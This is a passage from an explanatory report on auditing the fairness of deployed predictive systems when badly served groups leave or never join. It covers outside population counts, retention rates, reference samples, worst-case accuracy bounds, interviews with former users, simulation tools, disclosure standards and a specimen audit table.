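To find a missing group, an auditor needs evidence from outside the current sample or from an earlier date. The simplest evidence is a count of the people who should be in the sample.

### Comparing group shares with an outside count

Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency, matches job seekers with employers. Its staff search a commercial recruitment platform and send each employer a shortlist. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) analysed about 497,000 of its records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy, and compared the mix of candidates with Spain's labour force survey. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force but none of the candidates, an absence that comparing selection rates could not have revealed. A proportionate share would have been roughly 77,500 records.

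The method needs official statistics that match the system's area, period and categories. It can detect a shortfall but not explain it. A total absence, as in Barcelona, suggests a filter or a gap in the data more than thousands of people each giving up. The agency kept no record of which profiles the platform left out of its search results, which makes it harder to tell at what stage older people disappeared.

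Missing labels also weaken the comparison. In Barcelona, 24% of records lacked the candidate's gender. If 40% of an agency's records list the candidate as a woman and 24% list no gender, women's true share could be anywhere from 40% to 64%. Official counts, such as the American census, miss people too. A group's share can also look normal after its worst-served members have left. This happens by round 13 of the 95/65 example, in which the model serves half of Group B well and half badly.

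### Counting arrivals and departures

An operator can calculate each group's arrival and retention rates if it logs when each person joined, when they were last active and which group they belong to. It can then tell whether a group has stopped joining or its members keep leaving. This is one of the easiest checks because it doesn't require knowing whether the system's predictions were correct. In the 90/80 example, the retention gap is 10 percentage points in the first round, long before B falls below 2% of users.

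But survivorship bias can affect retention rates too. In the version of the 95/65 example with a steady flow of newcomers, 91% of B's members stay each round, compared with 90% of A's, because most of the badly served people have already left. Among people in their first round, only 80% of B stay, compared with 90% of A. An auditor therefore has to calculate retention separately by time since entry.

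Even then, the method misses cases where both groups leave at the same rate but only one loses its worst-served members. It also misses people who never joined. And it requires a rule for when someone counts as having left, which depends on the service, since a month of inactivity can suggest that someone has stopped using a voice assistant but not that they have left a mortgage lender.

### Testing the model on everyone who entered

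An auditor who tests the model on a whole entry cohort, including the people who have since left, gets 90% for A and 80% for B in any round of the 95/65 example, so the system fails with a 5-point tolerance. This test requires the leavers' records and the correct answer for each of them. A speech recogniser's operator can store recordings and transcripts from the start, but a lender may never learn whether a former applicant would have repaid.

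A fixed reference sample avoids part of this problem. The auditor collects people's records and the correct answers once, before many people have left, and tests every later version of the model on those records. In round 18 of the example with retraining, so few of B's members remain that the margin of error on the accuracy gap is 22 points. With a reference sample that still holds B's original 300 records, the auditor would estimate the gap at 19 points, give or take 6.

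Reference samples go out of date because people change and new kinds of users arrive. Garcia Bourrée et al. use the term "population bias" for the error from testing a system on people unlike those it serves. An operator that knows which people are in the sample can also tune the model to do well on them, so an outside auditor should hold the sample and replace part of it regularly.

Keeping an old copy of the model can help too. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* compares each updated model with the unchanged first version on the same new sample. Its measure is

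D = average over periods of (|gap under the updated model| − |gap under the first model|)

A negative D means that updating reduced the disparity, on average, compared with leaving the model alone. The comparison was designed for judging updates, but an auditor could also use the first model's results to notice that the population is changing. In the 95/65 example, A's lead over B falls from 10 points to −1. The model hasn't changed, so if the fall is too large to be chance, the population it is used on must have changed. The auditor would still have to find out whether some people left, others arrived or the same people changed.

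### What can the auditor prove about people who left?

Suppose the auditor of the 95/65 example arrives after five rounds and has no reference sample. Of the 300 people in B's entry cohort, 133 remain, and the model is right about 91% of them, or roughly 122 people. The auditor has no outcomes for the other 167. If the model would be wrong about all of them, its accuracy for the cohort is 122/300, or 41%. If it would be right about all of them, its accuracy is 289/300, or 96%. In general,

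s × a ≤ accuracy for the entry cohort ≤ s × a + (1 − s)

where s is the fraction of the cohort that remains and a is the measured accuracy for those people. For A, with 413 of 700 people remaining and 90% accuracy, the bounds are 53% and 94%.

These are worst-case bounds, because they allow any outcome for the people who left. A's lead over B could be anything from −43 to 54 points, so the auditor can't tell which group the model serves better. Testing more current users would measure their accuracy more precisely, but it wouldn't narrow the gap between each group's accuracy bounds, which is 1 − s, the fraction of that group that left.

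Assumptions about the leavers can narrow the bounds.

| Assumption about people who left | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53–94% | 41–96% | −43 to 54 points |
| The model serves them no better than those who stayed | 53–90% | 41–91% | −38 to 49 points |
| They resemble those who stayed and have the same recorded features | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| They resemble those who stayed in general | 90% | 91% | −1 point |

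The last assumption needs no extra data, but it introduces survivorship bias, which here overstates accuracy for B by 11 points. The second is plausible if bad service drives people away, but false if a competitor attracted the best-served members first. It also leaves the direction of the gap unknown.

The third gives the right answer, provided the operator recorded at entry whatever distinguishes the two halves of B. The auditor measures accuracy in each half and weights the halves by their original sizes, which gives (95% + 65%)/2 = 80%. But only 17 people remain in the badly served half, so the margin of error is about 12 points.

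Whether weighting works also depends on why people leave. Pfohl and colleagues analyse models that make the best possible predictions for the people in the data. Those predictions are also the best possible for the full population if selection into the data depends only on group membership and the features the model uses, but they may not be if selection also depends on people's outcomes. Someone who leaves because the system misjudged them is selected partly by their outcome, so weighting by recorded features may not be enough.

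A stronger assumption is that each person's chance of staying equals the model's accuracy for them, as in the example. First-round retention of 80% would then imply 80% accuracy, without any test. But departures for other reasons, such as moving house, would also count as evidence against the model.

### Interviewing people who left

Interviews with former users can replace some of these assumptions with evidence. They are the most direct way to learn whether someone left because of the model's mistakes, a cheaper competitor or a lack of interest. The auditor needs contact details and permission to use them. If former users agree to a new test, or say what the right decision would have been, the auditor can estimate the model's accuracy for people who left.

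In the 95/65 example, the model is correct for 71% of the people who left B. An auditor who obtained results for 100 of them, chosen at random, would estimate accuracy for the whole cohort at about 80%, give or take 5 points.

Many people who left won't reply, and those who had the worst experience may be the least willing to talk to the company. If the auditor contacts everyone who left and assumes nothing about those who don't reply, more than about 81% of leavers in each group would have to reply before the auditor could conclude from the bounds that the model is worse for B, even if the replies are perfectly representative. Few voluntary surveys reach that response rate. A lower rate can be useful only if the auditor makes some assumption about the people who didn't reply.

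Former users may also misremember why they left or give a polite reason. Interviews with them miss people who never joined, so an auditor who suspects that a system's reputation deters people needs a separate survey of the eligible population.

### Simulating the feedback before release

An operator can look for the problem before anyone has left. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that simulates how a system and its population may change together. The developer supplies the design options under consideration, a fairness criterion, and a model of the environment. The environment model consists of a dataset representing the population and a partly random rule for how decisions change it.

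FairSense simulates each combination of options many times and records how far unfairness rises above its starting level. A regression then estimates how much each option or uncertain assumption contributes to that rise. The model of the environment doesn't have to be exact, because the results are meant to show developers which choices deserve attention. A developer who doesn't know how much a refusal lowers a credit score can try several values and see whether the difference matters.

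She and colleagues tried the tool on lending, opioid risk scores and predictive policing. In the lending case, the gap in approval rates grew by more than 5 points in about 45% of the 768 combinations. Whether the lender maximised its returns or satisfied equal opportunity explained 77% of the variation, and the equal-opportunity lender produced more long-term unfairness. In the policing case, the biggest influence was how many crimes police discovered outside the areas where the model sent them.

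Simulating all the lending combinations took 2.3 hours. Simulating only 33 of them took six minutes and ranked the influences in nearly the same order. Simulating all the combinations in the policing case took about 119 hours.

The lending simulation changes applicants' credit scores but has no rule for applicants who give up. To look for suppression, a developer would have to add a retention rule and try several strengths, since the true one is usually unknown before release. The developer should also measure fairness for everyone who entered the simulation, because measuring it only for those who remain would reproduce the survivorship bias. She et al. did not check their predictions against real deployments, and they point out that doing so would mean running a system in every configuration on real people and harming some of them. A simulation can therefore identify a risk worth monitoring,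 but it can't establish that a group has disappeared.

### Absent labels and absent people

Several recent proposals cover what a fairness audit should disclose when data are incomplete. Most deal with people who are in the records but lack a label such as race.

The latest revision of Tomar's study of incomplete demographic data lists nine items that every audit report should include. Among them are how many records lack labels, whether some groups lose labels more often than others, which group is worst off, and how much the audit's conclusion changes when the auditor reruns the audit with complete labels. Tomar argues that the standard places little burden on institutions because it requires no demographic data they don't already hold. For the same reason, it can't reveal a missing group, since a report could supply all nine items correctly for the people who remain without mentioning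 those who left.

*Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, by Gosciak, Balagopalan and colleagues, studies the effect of recording patients' race late. In records of 5.3 million American primary care patients, 73% had their race recorded after a delay. The researchers repeated the same comparison of health outcomes for a fixed cohort of about 1.8 million patients from early 2018 as the missing race labels arrived. At first, only 59% of the cohort had a recorded race. In Arkansas, the first assessment found almost no difference in hypertension between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients. Three years later, with nearly complete labels for the same patients and the same quarter, the gap was more than 5 points. Estimating race from names and addresses did not significantly reduce such errors across all the outcomes.

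An auditor looking for departures should also hold the cohort fixed. But Gosciak and colleagues had to exclude about 900,000 patients whose race was never recorded in a usable form. Race is often recorded through repeated contact, so patients who came once and never returned may well be overrepresented among those excluded, and a missing race label can be a sign that a patient left.

*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* comes closer to accounting for absent people. It asks auditors to report group counts and margins of error, and also to state which population their comparison covers, how they sampled it and how each group's results changed. If a group needed for the comparison has no usable records in any period, the auditor reports an "insufficient-audit flag" and the full possible range, which can run from −100 to 100 points. This works only if the auditor listed the group in advance,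 because a list made from the current data would leave out a group that has disappeared, and the report would have no row or flag for it.

The choice of population can also determine whether a gap appears to narrow or widen. In the paper's census example about employment, updating the models narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 points when every record counted equally. With the same predictions, the gap widened by 0.53 points when the researchers weighted each record by the number of people it represented.

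In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) ask which changes to a model would leave its demographic parity gap as the auditor found it, so that a company can make them without a new audit. Their result does not cover people leaving the population, which is how B disappears in the 90/80 example even though the operator never changes the model.

Even people who remain in a company's data can be hard to assess when an auditor has limited access to it. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. Some auditors received only summary statistics, while others received individual records with or without the model's outputs. Common ways of protecting privacy, such as removing details or anonymising records, could greatly increase the errors in audits that used individual records.

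### Privacy, cost and the audited firm's incentives

Testing a model on people who left requires keeping their data after they have gone. They may have left partly because they distrusted the operator, and European data protection law requires companies to hold no more personal data than they need. Some methods need much less data than others. To track arrival and retention rates, an operator can keep monthly totals by group and delete the individual records. Zaccour and colleagues note that adding random noise to protect privacy works well for such summary statistics. An error of two or three people hardly affects a count of 300, though it could conceal the last few members of a group. A reference sample needs individual records, but an operator can ask for consent when people join and let an independent body hold the data.

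Outside counts and retention rates are fairly cheap to collect, so an auditor can start with them and pay for interviews or new tests only where those figures show a shortfall. Even a well-funded test may be inconclusive. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* reports that when the true disparity is close to the tolerance, an audit often needs many samples and may run out of budget before reaching a conclusion.

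Auditors may not need access to a model's internal workings to find a missing group, though they often ask for it and companies resist because it could expose trade secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers and tested how well a simulated auditor could estimate each one's demographic parity gap. More queries and more computing power improved the estimates more than access to the model's internals. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could trade one resource for another, and that the same analysis could cover documents and logs. An auditor looking for a missing group might reasonably give up access to the internals in exchange for a log of arrivals and departures and permission to run the model on a reference sample.

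The company has some reason to cooperate, since losing customers usually means losing revenue, and many firms already track departures, though not by race or sex. But if a company passes the audit only because badly served people left, finding out why they left won't improve its result. It also can't fail a test based on leavers if it keeps no record of them. Zaccour and colleagues point out that third-party auditors mostly get data on the audited organisation's terms, and warn that an organisation can appear transparent by releasing data too poor to reveal disparities.

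Companies with bad audit results may also have kept them private. Galdón-Clavell cites a study of New York's hiring audits by Wright and colleagues, who found published reports for only 5% of the employers covered. Of those reports, 96% gave passing impact ratios. If a regulator accepts "not assessed" as a verdict without any consequence, a company is better off keeping no records than keeping records that might show a failure. The regulator should therefore attach a consequence, such as a deadline for collecting the missing evidence.

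### A specimen audit table

The table below describes an invented service after five rounds. Groups A and B come from the 95/65 example, scaled up to 10,000 entrants. The model passes for a group if it is right at least 85% of the time, after allowing for the margin of error. A fixed minimum allows each group to be judged separately, whereas comparing a group with A would add all the uncertainty about the people who left A. "Retained" means still using the service, and "tested" means the auditor has a correct answer to compare with the model's prediction.

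| Group | Eligible | Entered | Retained | Tested | Accuracy in test | Verdict for current users | Verdict for everyone who entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 7,000 | 4,133 | 1,000 | 90% | Pass | Not assessed (53–94%) |
| B | 10,000 | 3,000 | 1,335 | 1,000 | 91% | Pass | Not assessed (41–96%) |
| C | 4,000 | 1,200 | 1,100 | 800 | 80% | Fail | Fail (73–82%) |
| D | 5,000 | 2,000 | 1,960 | 1,000 | 92% | Pass | Pass (90–92%) |
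| E | 2,000 | 600 | 0 | 0 | – | Not assessed | Not assessed (0–100%) |
| F | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | Not assessed | Not assessed |

The ranges in the last column are worst-case bounds and don't include the margin of error. So few people left C and D that C fails and D passes regardless of what happened to those who left. A static audit would report only current users' results for the first four groups. It would have no rows for E, whose members all left, or F, whose members never joined.

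In the table, B has kept 44% of its entrants and A 59%. This difference doesn't prove that the operator drove anyone away, but the auditor might start by testing the model on the stored records of people who left either group. If those records are complete, the test will show 90% accuracy for A's cohort and 80% for B's, and the two entries in the last column will become a pass and a fail.
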